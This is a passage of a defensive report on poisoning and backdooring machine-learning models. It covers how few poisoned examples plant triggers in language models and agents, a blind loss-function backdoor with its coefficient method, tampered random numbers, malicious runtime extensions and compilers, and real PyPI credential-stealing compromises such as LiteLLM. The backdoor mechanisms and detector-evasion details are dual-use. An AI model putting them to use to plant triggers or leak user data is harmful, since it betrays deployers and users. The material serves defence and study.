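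Later work supports the basic mechanism but gives less reason for alarm about the size of the effect. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) analyzes mathematically why moving records between batches slows learning in two related training methods. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) examines the more ambitious aim of steering training to a particular set of weights and concludes that reordering is unlikely to achieve it.

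In the most recent test, *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who knows the model completely and chooses the first 100 of 60,000 MNIST images. After five passes, accuracy was modestly lower, at 95.0% compared with 95.9% for honest training. They ran each setting only once, on a small network, so some of that difference may be chance. When they instead added 200 artificial images, all with the same label, accuracy in most cases fell to between 86% and 88%, even though the training code shuffled the data.

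An attacker who controls the bank's loader can switch labels, which is simpler than reordering records and probably more effective. Ordering attacks matter more when the corrupted component cannot alter records without detection. For example, if a storage service delivers records and the training script checks each one against a hash, the service can still change their order because every record would pass the check.

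A team would notice a collapse in accuracy but might miss a signal hidden in the order of the training examples. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) warns that such a signal can make training faster and improve the usual measurements, so the team would see an unusually good run. It recommends having a process independent of the training shuffle the data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes deriving the order from the dataset, so that changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different order. An auditor could then work out what the order should have been.

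### How many examples an attacker has to change

Researchers used to describe data poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which made large datasets look safer than small ones. An attacker who needs to poison 0.1% of a billion documents, for example, has to plant a million. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs grows with the dataset.

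They trained language models from scratch (*pretraining*) at four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At each size, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the ordinary text at random points. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random word fragments, so the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They also varied the amount of clean text, training 72 models in total.

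The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Souly and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading commercial models, and they implanted simple behaviours that are easy to measure.

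The pretraining result doesn't establish that 250 records would be enough to backdoor the bank's model, even though they would make up 0.25% of the 100,000 messages in the example pipeline, a far larger share than in the experiment. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), and hundreds of them trained the model to do the same thing, whereas a relabelled customer message contributes a single wrong label. Pretraining also starts from random weights, while fine-tuning makes smaller adjustments to a model that already works. Finally, a backdoor from pretraining has to survive all later training, but the bank releases its model straight after fine-tuning.

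Experiments on fine-tuning itself are a better guide. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German when its input contained a trigger. Boisvert and colleagues put poisoned recordings directly into their agents' training data to find the smallest number of them that worked.

| Experiment | Behaviour | Training examples | Poisoned examples | How often the trigger worked |
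|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Answers in German | 1,000 to 100,000 | 50 to 90 | Over 80% |
| Shop agent | Leaks customer details | 4,000 | 40 | 0% |
| Shop agent | Leaks customer details | 4,000 | 80 | 1% |
| Shop agent | Leaks customer details | 4,000 | 100 | 97% |
| Web agent | Leaks the user's goal | 45,000 | 225 | Above 0% (the fewest that worked at all) |
| Web agent | Leaks the user's goal | 45,000 | 454 | 99% |

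The largest GPT-3.5-turbo dataset was the same size as the bank's, and between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, less than 0.1% of the dataset, were enough. In the agent results, just twenty more recordings took the shop agent from almost no leaks to almost constant ones, so a trial with few poisoned records could give false reassurance.

For a third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to their results. If n is the total number of examples and p the number of poisoned ones, the success rate is roughly

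0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The attacker therefore needs only about four more examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger. The researchers caution that slightly different data could have produced a different formula, so the weak effect of dataset size is more reliable than the exact numbers.

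Other conditions mattered more than size. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers made the training steps smaller. The wording of the trigger also had a large effect. In the web experiments, when 5% of the data was poisoned, a trigger of natural-looking text worked 98% of the time, while a random string of the same length worked only 8% of the time.

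The position of the poisoned examples also mattered. In the Llama experiments, they worked best when spread through the whole run. When they all came at the start, the clean examples that followed mostly removed the backdoor. A hundred poisoned examples at the end worked if the training steps stayed the same size but failed if the steps shrank towards the end, as they do in many training set-ups. An attacker who edits the stored file loses control over position when the team shuffles the data, but one who controls the loader can choose when each altered record appears.

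It is less clear how easily further clean training can remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that about 100 corrective examples of the right behaviour reduced the success rate of the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor to below 30%. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned a shop agent, originally trained on half-poisoned data, on up to 5,000 clean samples, and its backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. Those samples never paired the trigger with the right response, which may explain much of the difference. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't deliberately create such pairs.

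None of these experiments used a model that sorts short messages into two groups, so they don't give the bank a safe number of altered records. They do show that altering a small percentage of the data can be enough, so the bank should treat any tool that can alter even a hundred records as able to plant a backdoor. It could get a more relevant figure by fine-tuning test copies of its own model with a harmless trigger in 25, 50, 100 and 250 of the messages.

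## How training code can corrupt the model

Malicious training software can corrupt a model even if every batch of data reaches the training framework unaltered. Tampering with the loss function, the *optimiser* (which uses the slopes of the loss to update the weights), the random-number generator or any extension that speeds up the calculations can change what the model learns. If the malicious tool is instead one that saves, converts or runs the model after training, the team may still have a clean copy of the weights.

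### A corrupted loss function

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020), the main experiment on code poisoning, assumes an attacker who changes only the code that calculates the loss, for example by slipping an edit into an open-source library. The rest of the training code, including the optimiser, stays the same. The attacker knows the model's task and roughly what data and network the team will use, but never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model, which is why the researchers call the attack blind.

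This attacker has much less access than a malicious package running under the bank's account, so the experiment shows how much harm an attacker can do through one small part of the training software.

The corrupted loss function first calculates the ordinary loss on a batch. It then makes altered copies of the records in memory, with the trigger added and the labels changed to suit the attacker, and runs the model on them to get a second loss. Finally, it returns a weighted sum of the two:

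ℓ = α₀ℓₘ + α₁ℓₕ

Here ℓₘ is the loss on the ordinary task, ℓₕ is the loss on the hidden task, and α₀ and α₁ are coefficients that add up to 1. The framework adjusts the model's weights to reduce the sum, which trains the model on both tasks. The altered copies disappear after the batch, and the dataset file never changes.

Suppose the hidden task in the example pipeline is to label any message containing a certain phrase as "other". The model gives the customer's complaint a 0.6 probability of being fraud, so the ordinary loss is 0.51, as before. The corrupted code adds the phrase to a copy of the complaint and labels the copy "other". The model has not yet learned to react to the phrase, so it gives "other" a probability of 0.4, and the hidden loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. With coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2, the function returns

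0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.59

Nobody reading the training log would find a loss of 0.59 strange.

### How the code chooses the coefficients

If α₁ is too small, the model won't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, accuracy on ordinary inputs falls and the team may notice. The right value depends on the data and the model, which the attacker never sees, and it can change during training. A blind attacker also can't try several values and keep the best.

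Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code therefore calculates the coefficients during the run, using an existing method called the multiple gradient descent algorithm. For each task, it works out the *gradient*, the list of slopes of that task's loss against every weight in the model. It then finds the coefficients that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

minimise ‖α₀∇ℓₘ + α₁∇ℓₕ‖², with α₀ + α₁ = 1 and neither coefficient negative

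The weights 0.8 and 0.2 could arise if the ordinary gradient has length 1, the hidden gradient has length 2, and the two are at right angles. The squared length of the combination is then α₀² + 4α₁², which, for weights that sum to 1, is smallest when α₀ is 0.8 and α₁ is 0.2. With these values, a small training step reduces both losses at the same rate. With weights of 0.5 each, the hidden loss would fall four times as fast as the ordinary one.

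Fixed coefficients may be less of an obstacle than this argument suggests, so a cruder attack might work well enough. The researchers compared fixed and calculated coefficients on a model that read handwritten numbers and had two hidden tasks. With three equal, fixed coefficients, the model reached 94.5% accuracy on the ordinary task and 93% to 94% on the hidden ones. With calculated coefficients, it reached 96.0% on the ordinary task and about 95% on the others. The paper describes the gain on the ordinary task as at least 3%, but its figures show a gain of 1.6 percentage points. The comparison covers only one set of tasks.

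### What the corrupted models learned

The experiments covered four ordinary tasks. In the table, "honest" means a model trained with the original loss function.

| Ordinary task | Trigger | Hidden task | Ordinary accuracy, honest | Ordinary accuracy, corrupted | Hidden task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects (trained from scratch) | Nine-pixel pattern | Answer "hen" | 65.3% | 65.3% | 99% |
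| Recognise objects (fine-tuned) | Nine-pixel pattern | Answer "hen" | 69.1% | 69.1% | 99% |
| Recognise objects (fine-tuned) | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1% | 68.9% | 99% |
| Recognise objects (fine-tuned) | A toy in the scene | Answer "hen" | 69.1% | 68.7% | 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | Pixel patterns | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8% | 96.0% | 95% |
| Count the faces in a photo | One pixel | Identify four people | 87.3% | 86.9% | 62% |
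| Judge film reviews | A director's name | Answer "positive" | 91.4% | 91.3% | 98% |

Accuracy on the ordinary task never fell by more than 0.4 percentage points, too little for the bank's test on 1,000 messages to detect reliably.

The film review experiment is the most similar to the bank's project. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on 10,000 reviews, using a corrupted loss function that trained it to treat any review containing a trigger, the name of the director Ed Wood, as positive. The corrupted model labelled 98% of the test reviews containing the trigger as positive, compared with 53% for an honestly trained model. The attacker doesn't have to send the model anything, because real reviewers mention the name. If the trigger in the bank's model were the name of a payment company, genuine customers would activate it by naming the company when they reported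 fraud.

Some of the hidden tasks had little to do with the ordinary one. When shown the number 73, the number-reading model answered 10, the sum of the digits, if one trigger was present and 21, their product, if another was. The face-counting model's hidden task was to identify people, which it did by answering with a number that stood for one of four individuals. It was right only 62% of the time, but a model without the hidden task scored 4%, and the researchers had not designed the network to recognise individuals.

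The researchers also got the corrupted models past the backdoor detectors of the time. All the models were small by today's standards, so the accuracy figures may not apply to large language models. The basic method probably carries over, because large models also learn by reducing a loss that code calculates.

### Slower training as a warning sign

The attack takes extra computing time and memory. For an ordinary batch, the framework makes one forward pass, which runs the model, and one backward pass, which calculates the slopes. The full attack adds one forward and two backward passes. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, an attacked batch takes about 2.7 times as long as an ordinary one.

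A team would probably notice if training took nearly three times as long as usual, but the attacker can make the slowdown much smaller. The malicious code can reuse coefficients it has already calculated, wait until the model is almost trained, or alter only some of the batches. On the same rough estimate, attacking one batch in ten would add about 17% to the training time. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested a version that altered half the records in one batch in ten. Across a range of training settings, the film review model's ordinary accuracy was between 90.4% and 91.2%, compared with 90.7% to 91.4% for training without the attack.

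Training time also varies for harmless reasons, such as a different batch size or another job on the same machine. To interpret a slow run, the team needs to know how long the same job takes with clean code on the same hardware. If the attack starts partway through training, the team can instead compare later batches with earlier ones. A run that suddenly slows down when its loss levels off is worth investigating.

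### What tests of the loss function would catch

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at the tests that came with three popular training libraries, fairseq, transformers and fast.ai. The tests checked the shape of the loss (whether the function returned the right arrangement of numbers) but not its value. A function that returned 0.59 when the correct answer was 0.51 would have passed. The researchers said values are hard to test because results on graphics processors vary with the hardware and with randomness.

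That finding is from 2020, and the libraries have changed a great deal since then, so a team should check the tests in the version it uses before assuming that the gap remains or has been closed. The team can also write its own test that runs the loss function on an ordinary processor with a few fixed records and a small fixed model, then compares the result with an independently calculated value. The test can allow for small rounding differences with a margin much narrower than the difference between 0.51 and 0.59.

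A test like this would catch code that attacks every batch, as the attack did in the fine-tuning experiments, but it could miss code that is inactive at first. When the researchers trained the object-recognition model from scratch, the attack stayed inactive until the loss fell below 2. An untrained model that chooses between 1,000 classes has a loss of about ln 1,000, or 6.9, so a test on an untrained model would have found nothing wrong. Testing a well-trained model too would solve that problem, but the researchers also describe a version that tracks the loss over 100 batches and acts only once the loss has stopped falling quickly, so a short test would end before the attack started.

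The closest recent evidence on testing concerns random numbers. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examined 13 machine learning frameworks and libraries. Most checked basic properties, such as whether the same starting value always produced the same numbers. A biased generator can pass that check if it is biased in the same way every time. Statistical tests, which compare the numbers with the distribution they should follow, were rare. TensorFlow tested two of its 11 distributions, and only in some set-ups. PyTorch tested a module that its training functions don't use. JAX Privacy, which adds random noise to protect personal data, tested the one distribution it offers.

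### Tampered random numbers

Training code calculates most of its random numbers by a fixed method from a starting value, called the *seed*. Anyone who knows the seed and the method can work out the whole sequence. Prabhu and colleagues found, for example, that Keras used the text "global_seed" as its default seed. A fixed default seed is useful for repeating an experiment, but an outsider could use it to predict the numbers, and a malicious package can go further and choose them.

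Training code uses random numbers to shuffle and augment data, so a tampered generator gives an attacker some of the same options as a malicious loader or augmentation tool. It also opens two other routes:

- *Initial weights.* Training normally starts from random weights. If they all start out the same, they receive the same updates and the model learns nothing useful. Smaller changes can lower accuracy or make training slower, and the attacker doesn't need to see the data.
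- *Dropout.* Many training programs switch off random parts of the network in each step so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. By choosing which parts to switch off, an attacker can make the model learn less about certain classes.

Prabhu and colleagues collected these attacks from earlier research and didn't reproduce them. The two in the list mostly make a model worse or less fair, so they are closer to sabotage than to a backdoor. An attacker who can replace the random-number generator can often replace the loss function too, which offers more control. The generator may still be an attractive target because few people check it.

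Tampering with random numbers can also change a finished model's output without changing its weights. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on image generators that start with random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. The attack replaces the function that supplies the noise with one that always returns noise of the attacker's choice. When the user typed the description the attacker had expected, three versions of Stable Diffusion produced the attacker's picture exactly, in every trial. When the attacker didn't know the description, the pictures were only somewhat more alike than usual.

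You et al. call the attack "inherently undetectable", which is too strong. A user who entered the same description twice would get the same picture both times, which would look suspicious in a program that normally gives a different one. In their experiments, the attack affected only the use of the model, so a team could fix the problem by removing the malicious package.

### Malicious runtime extensions

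A *runtime* is the software that carries out a model's calculations on a particular machine. Many runtimes accept extensions from other developers, because no single supplier can write fast code for every kind of processor. These extensions often work directly on the model's numbers in memory to avoid the delay of copying them.

In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime that could read and change gradients before the optimiser used them, without any change to the training script or loss function. An extension in this position can influence the weights almost as directly as a malicious optimiser.

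Their backdoor attack also needed an accomplice who could add an image to the training data. The image had a wrong label and contained both the trigger and a faint mark that looked like noise. The extension recognised the mark using a secret it shared with the accomplice, then removed the mark so that the model would learn the trigger instead. It put the image into the next 200 batches and multiplied the resulting gradients by five, which gave one image roughly the influence of a thousand.

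The table gives the results for a single poisoned image with a plain white square as the trigger. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs.

| Dataset | Trigger works, honest runtime | Trigger works, malicious extension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 94.7% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 92.9% |

The paper's introduction claims success rates of over 97% on all three datasets, which is higher than the results given here. These results are still striking. The data poisoning experiments that needed dozens or hundreds of altered examples all assumed training code that had not been tampered with. If an extension can multiply the effect of an altered example, a team can't rely on those numbers to decide how much tampering is too little to matter.

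The researchers first ran the attack in a Python script, then repeated it inside ONNX Runtime with almost identical results. The second test started from a model they had already trained, and the malicious extension was active only during a final round of fine-tuning. This test confirms that the attack works in real software, but doesn't add an independent set of full training runs.

What an extension can access depends on the runtime. According to Rahaman and colleagues, ONNX Runtime gives extensions unusually broad access during training. In PyTorch, code running in the same process can access similar information through *hooks*, which are points where the framework lets other code run. An extension for TensorRT, which runs finished models, can access only the inputs to its part of the calculation.

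The backdoor attack alters training, so the damage stays in the model's weights after the team removes the extension. The paper also describes extensions that work without an accomplice. Some sabotage training or change the labels of a chosen group of records, while others alter a finished model's answers as it runs.

Attackers can use Python packages as well as extensions. Rahaman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz in which a compromised package inserted backdoors and stole weights through memory it shared with a machine learning program. The experiment tracker in the example pipeline shares a process with the training framework, so it might be able to do the same.

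Common security checks are a weak defence here. A valid signature doesn't show what an extension does to the gradients. The researchers ran five malware scanners on their extension, and none flagged it. They note that the scanners had no rules for this kind of attack, so the result doesn't show that scanners could never detect one. They also tried monitoring the timing and activity of each layer of the model, but this detected the attack no better than chance.

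### Saving, converting and compiling the model

A malicious saving tool can write different weights to disk from the ones training produced. As with a malicious cleaning tool, a hash the team computes afterwards won't reveal the change. Comparing the file with an earlier saved copy may not help, because the weights change throughout training. To detect the change, the team would need an independent copy of the final weights made before the tool ran.

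Teams often convert the saved model before releasing it, commonly by *quantisation*, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save space. Clifford and colleagues cite work by Ma and others on backdoors that stay inactive in the full-precision model and activate after quantisation. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes a similar attack in which the model behaves normally until it is compiled, when small rounding differences introduced by the compiler activate the backdoor. In both cases, the attacker prepares the model in advance, and a conversion tool that has not been tampered with can activate the backdoor. The bank should therefore test the converted model, even if it has already tested the original.

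ImpNet, an attack by Clifford and colleagues, requires a malicious compiler. They modified TVM, a widely used compiler for machine learning models, so that it added a few extra operations to the compiled program. These operations check the input for a pattern and replace the model's answer if it is present. Otherwise, the model gives exactly the same answers as before. The effect on its speed is negligible.

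One of the researchers' triggers for text is a particular spacing of the word "and". It uses seven gaps, each with nine possible lengths, which gives 9⁷ (about 4.8 million) combinations. The researchers searched all of Wikipedia and never found the combination they had chosen. The bank's 1,000 test messages would almost certainly not contain it. The extra operations do appear in the compiled program. When the researchers translated the program back into a more readable form, these operations added about 600 lines to a section of 12,000. The researchers concluded that an analyst who knew about the attack might find the operations, but other analysts generally wouldn't.

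ImpNet affects only the compiled model. If the bank discovered that its compiler was malicious, it could remove the backdoor by recompiling the saved weights with a clean compiler. If the loss function had been malicious, the saved weights would be corrupted too, and the bank would have to repeat the fine-tuning from the published model.

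## What attackers have done with compromised AI development tools

The poisoning attacks described so far were experiments by researchers. Criminals have also compromised real AI development tools, but in the publicly reported cases they mainly stole passwords, keys and access tokens. In five of the six cases documented well enough to compare, the attacker published malicious versions of a genuine package on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry from which pip normally downloads packages. In the sixth, which was the earliest, the attacker gave a malicious package the same name as a genuine one.

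### Two early cases

The training framework PyTorch releases a test version every night. In December 2022, the nightly version needed a package called torchtriton, which the PyTorch team hosted in its own registry. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and when both registries had the name, pip installed the PyPI copy. Anyone who used pip to install the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package.

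According to PyTorch, the package collected environment variables, the user's keys for logging in to other computers, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It skipped files larger than about 100 kilobytes. It would have skipped the bank's 100,000 messages if they were stored in a single file, since at 200 characters each they would total 20 megabytes. Scripts and settings files, where people often leave passwords, are usually small enough to take.

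The malicious code ran only if a program imported the package, which PyTorch didn't do by default. The PyTorch team learned of it on 30 December. According to the cloud security company Wiz (2022), the package's creator claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data, but victims had no way to check this.

Two years later, an attacker targeted the release process of Ultralytics, a library for building models that recognise objects in images. According to Vumetric's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024), the library had almost 60 million downloads. The project built its packages in GitHub Actions, where a known type of flaw let the attacker run commands. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker tampered with the build cache, a store of files that the pipeline reuses. This made the packages malicious even though the source code was clean.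 The attacker then published a second round of malicious releases with a PyPI token that the project had never revoked.

The four malicious versions installed a program that used the victim's processor to mine cryptocurrency. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) found that the versions were available for more than 12 hours in total. Mining is hard to hide, and *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) describes a user who complained that the processor was running at 100%, and others who noticed that the package on PyPI didn't match the code on GitHub.

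Attestations helped the investigators, although they did not prevent this attack. They showed that the first malicious releases had come through the project's usual pipeline, so the investigators knew to look at the source code and the build. The later releases had no attestations, which pointed to a stolen token.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through one interface. A team might use it to generate or label training records. It often runs in environments that hold keys for several AI services, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. In March 2026, attackers reached it through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that ran in LiteLLM's CI pipeline.

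The attack took five days:

1. On 19 March a group known as TeamPCP used one of Trivy's own service accounts to publish a malicious version of the scanner. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on the GitHub component that runs Trivy, so pipelines that relied on those labels got the malicious version too.
2. LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy without fixing a version or checking a hash. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* traces this to a script that always fetched the newest release.
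3. The malicious scanner copied the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, as Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes.
4. On 24 March the attackers used the token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, without changing the source code on GitHub.

Snyk places the theft in GitHub Actions, while BoostSecurity names CircleCI, a different CI service. Both trace it to Trivy, and so does PyPI.

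In version 1.82.7, the malware ran when a program imported one part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 also installed a `.pth` file, so the malware ran every time Python started. The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the malware also tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines managed together) and could leave behind a program that kept checking for more code to run.

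Accounts differ on how long the compromised LiteLLM versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and Snyk gives about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and it is the best evidence because PyPI received the uploads and blocked the downloads. The first user report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI took most of the remaining time to act on it. LiteLLM's figure is therefore much too low, and a team that checked only its installations from those 40 minutes could have missed an infection.

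PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, or about 780 a minute. LiteLLM normally had about 1,700 installs a minute, so PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of installations installed whatever version was newest. Far fewer organisations were affected, because an automated pipeline may install the same package many times a day. In August the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

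People noticed the LiteLLM malware because a bug made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without the bug, it might have lasted longer, but researchers who scan new releases could still have found it. PyPI also quarantined malicious releases of telnyx, a package hit in the same campaign, after 3 hours 42 minutes because trusted researchers reported them. Trend Micro's claim that nobody would have noticed a better-written version of the LiteLLM malware is therefore probably too strong.

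### A tool that connects to company databases

A month later, attackers compromised elementary-data. This package checks data quality in projects built with dbt, a tool for reorganising data in company databases. According to TechRadar's *Top open source PyPI package with over 1 million downloads each month*, its users are mostly data engineers and analysts, whose work can include preparing the tables that training data come from.

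The attacker got in by posting a pull request comment that one of the project's GitHub workflows ran as a command, so there was no need to steal a maintainer's password. StepSecurity found that the attacker then used the workflow's token to forge a signed release and start the project's real publishing pipeline.

Version 0.23.3 was available from 22:20 UTC on Friday 24 April 2026 until 09:45 the next morning, according to Hacktron's *elementary-data @0.23.3*. Heise's *Script Injection and Data Theft* also reports a little over 11 hours. At an even rate, a million downloads a month would be about 16,000 in that time, though some would have been of older versions. A user found encoded malicious code in the package and warned the maintainers.

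Like the malware in LiteLLM, this malware took cloud keys, but it also looked for dbt connection files and logins to Snowflake, BigQuery and Redshift, three services that hold large company databases. Snyk's *Malicious Release of elementary-data PyPI Package Steals Cloud Credentials from Data Engineers* (2026) lists these targets. Trend Micro found that the malware also queried Amazon's cloud for passwords stored there, so a team that kept its passwords out of local files was still exposed.

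### A malicious release with a valid signature

After the March attack, LiteLLM made its release process much harder to abuse. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes signed Docker images (ready-to-run bundles of software), a private repository for releases, and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office. But on 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026).

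The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the final investigation into the attack. In May, somebody accidentally published the master key to an experimental LiteLLM service. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. On 10 October, the attacker used it to extract a GitHub token with full control of LiteLLM's repositories, then used that access to steal tokens from two engineers. Early reports had suggested that the attacker found access tokens in log files, but LiteLLM later corrected parts of its first account.

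LiteLLM had relaxed its rules earlier that week so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. The pipeline took the code from Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm. The package still had a valid signature because LiteLLM's pipeline had produced it, which is what the signature confirmed. Anyone who checked the build record for the exact repository name could have spotted the extra hyphen.

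The package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and the Docker images served the malicious build for about two and a half hours. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads from PyPI. LiteLLM was then getting about 23 million downloads a week, so this was around a fifth of the normal number for a period that long. In March, the share was nearly half. More users may have learned to pin their versions or delay updates, but the figures come from different sources and might not be fully comparable.

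The malware ran whenever Python started. Along with the usual credentials, it searched for AI coding tools' login files and AI service keys stored in LiteLLM's database. About four and a half hours after data left the victims' systems, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon keys to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz linked this to *LLMjacking*, in which criminals run AI services at the victim's expense.

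On 17 November, attackers used the same start-up mechanism against agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that three security companies caught the malicious versions, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2. The toolkit kept working normally while the malware copied credentials, including those for Hugging Face, a site where teams store and share models and datasets. *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that PyPI quarantined the first version after 31 minutes and the second after about eight, with an estimated 150 downloads.

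### How likely a team is to be affected

The table compares the six cases. The last column records what investigators reported, so "no" does not mean anyone checked every victim's data and models.

| Tool and date | Way in | Time available on PyPI | Reach | What the malware did | How it came to light | Data or weights reported changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Same name as a package in PyTorch's registry | Up to 5 days | Linux users of the nightly version | Copied keys and small files | PyTorch learned of it on 30 December | No |
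| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Build cache, then an old token | Over 12 hours | Almost 60 million earlier downloads | Mined cryptocurrency | Busy processors, and a mismatch with the source | No |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March 2026 | Token stolen through Trivy | 2 h 32 min | Over 119,000 downloads | Stole credentials, tried to spread | Machines crashed | No |
| elementary-data 0.23.3, April 2026 | Command hidden in a comment | 11 h 25 min | Over 1 million downloads a month, all versions | Stole credentials, including database logins | A user found the code | No |
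| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | Leaked key that was never cancelled | 1 h 44 min | About 49,000 downloads | Stole credentials, could fetch more code | Security companies analysed it the same day | No |
| agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, November 2026 | Attacker had publishing access | About 39 min | About 150 downloads (estimate) | Stole credentials, requested new ones | Security companies caught it | No |

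Four of the six cases date from 2026. A malicious release of mistralai, a library for using Mistral AI's models, also appeared that year. LiteLLM describes it as part of an attack on more than 170 other packages in May. The increase may be partly due to closer monitoring, since several companies now scan new packages. Treating these attacks as rare accidents would still be unwise, especially because attackers can use a token stolen in one attack to carry out the next.

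Suppose the bank had installed the newest version of LiteLLM once a day at a random time. Its chance of getting the malicious version would have been about 11% on the day of the March attack and 7% on the day of the October attack. If it had installed elementary-data this way, the chance would have been 48% over the 24 hours that included the attack. A pipeline that installed LiteLLM every hour would almost certainly have gotten the malicious version during both LiteLLM attacks. A team that kept an older, clean version throughout would have been safe.

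The times in the table also measure only how long people could download the package. Quarantine on PyPI doesn't remove copies already installed, so if nobody told the bank about the March attack, the malware would stay active until somebody rebuilt the environment.

### Why the record contains theft but no reported poisoning

The investigators of these six cases reported no altered training data or weights, either on victims' machines or in models and datasets hosted online. Attackers may prefer quick money, or some may be poisoning models undetected because nobody checks.

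Good evidence supports the first explanation. The Ultralytics attacker mined cryptocurrency, and the October attacker began testing stolen keys the same day. Trend Micro concluded that TeamPCP's campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure. The group had compromised many kinds of developer tools, and LiteLLM happened to use some of them.

Poisoning is also a poor fit for this kind of attack. A malicious release reaches thousands of unknown teams. Nearly all of them have credentials worth stealing, but very few are training a model that the attacker knows how to exploit. A stolen cloud key can be useful within hours. Criminals could make money from a fraud detector that ignored complaints about a particular payment company, but they would have to wait for a bank to train, test and release the model, then commit the fraud before anyone replaced it.

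ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* reports an analysis of the October malware by GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese security company. The analysts unpacked about 1,200 lines of code with 16 parts for collecting credentials and other secrets. They would probably have noticed if one of those parts had relabelled datasets or changed a loss function, so the main payload is unlikely to have contained a poisoning attack.

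Reading the malicious package would not reveal what the attackers did afterwards. The October malware could also download new code, and it checked every hour for an address to fetch it from. When researchers at the security company Socket looked on 21 October, the attacker had not supplied an address, but could have added one later. Attackers could also have used stolen credentials to change a victim's data without running any more malware on the victim's machine.

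The way people discovered these attacks gives some support to the second explanation. They noticed crashes, busy processors and suspicious code. Nobody found a compromised tool because a dataset had changed or a model had behaved strangely. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to replace their credentials, search for the malicious file and check which versions they had installed. It did not tell them to compare datasets with backups or to test models trained that day, so a victim who followed the advice exactly could have missed altered data.

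We can also learn little from public cases about attacks on a single company. PyPI received 13 user reports about the March malware, or roughly one for every 9,000 downloads. At that rate, a malicious package installed on ten machines at one bank would have about a 0.1% chance of prompting a report. The chance could be even lower, because the March malware crashed machines and a careful attacker would avoid that. Automated scanners might find the package if it were on PyPI, but not if the attacker had placed it in the bank's private registry.

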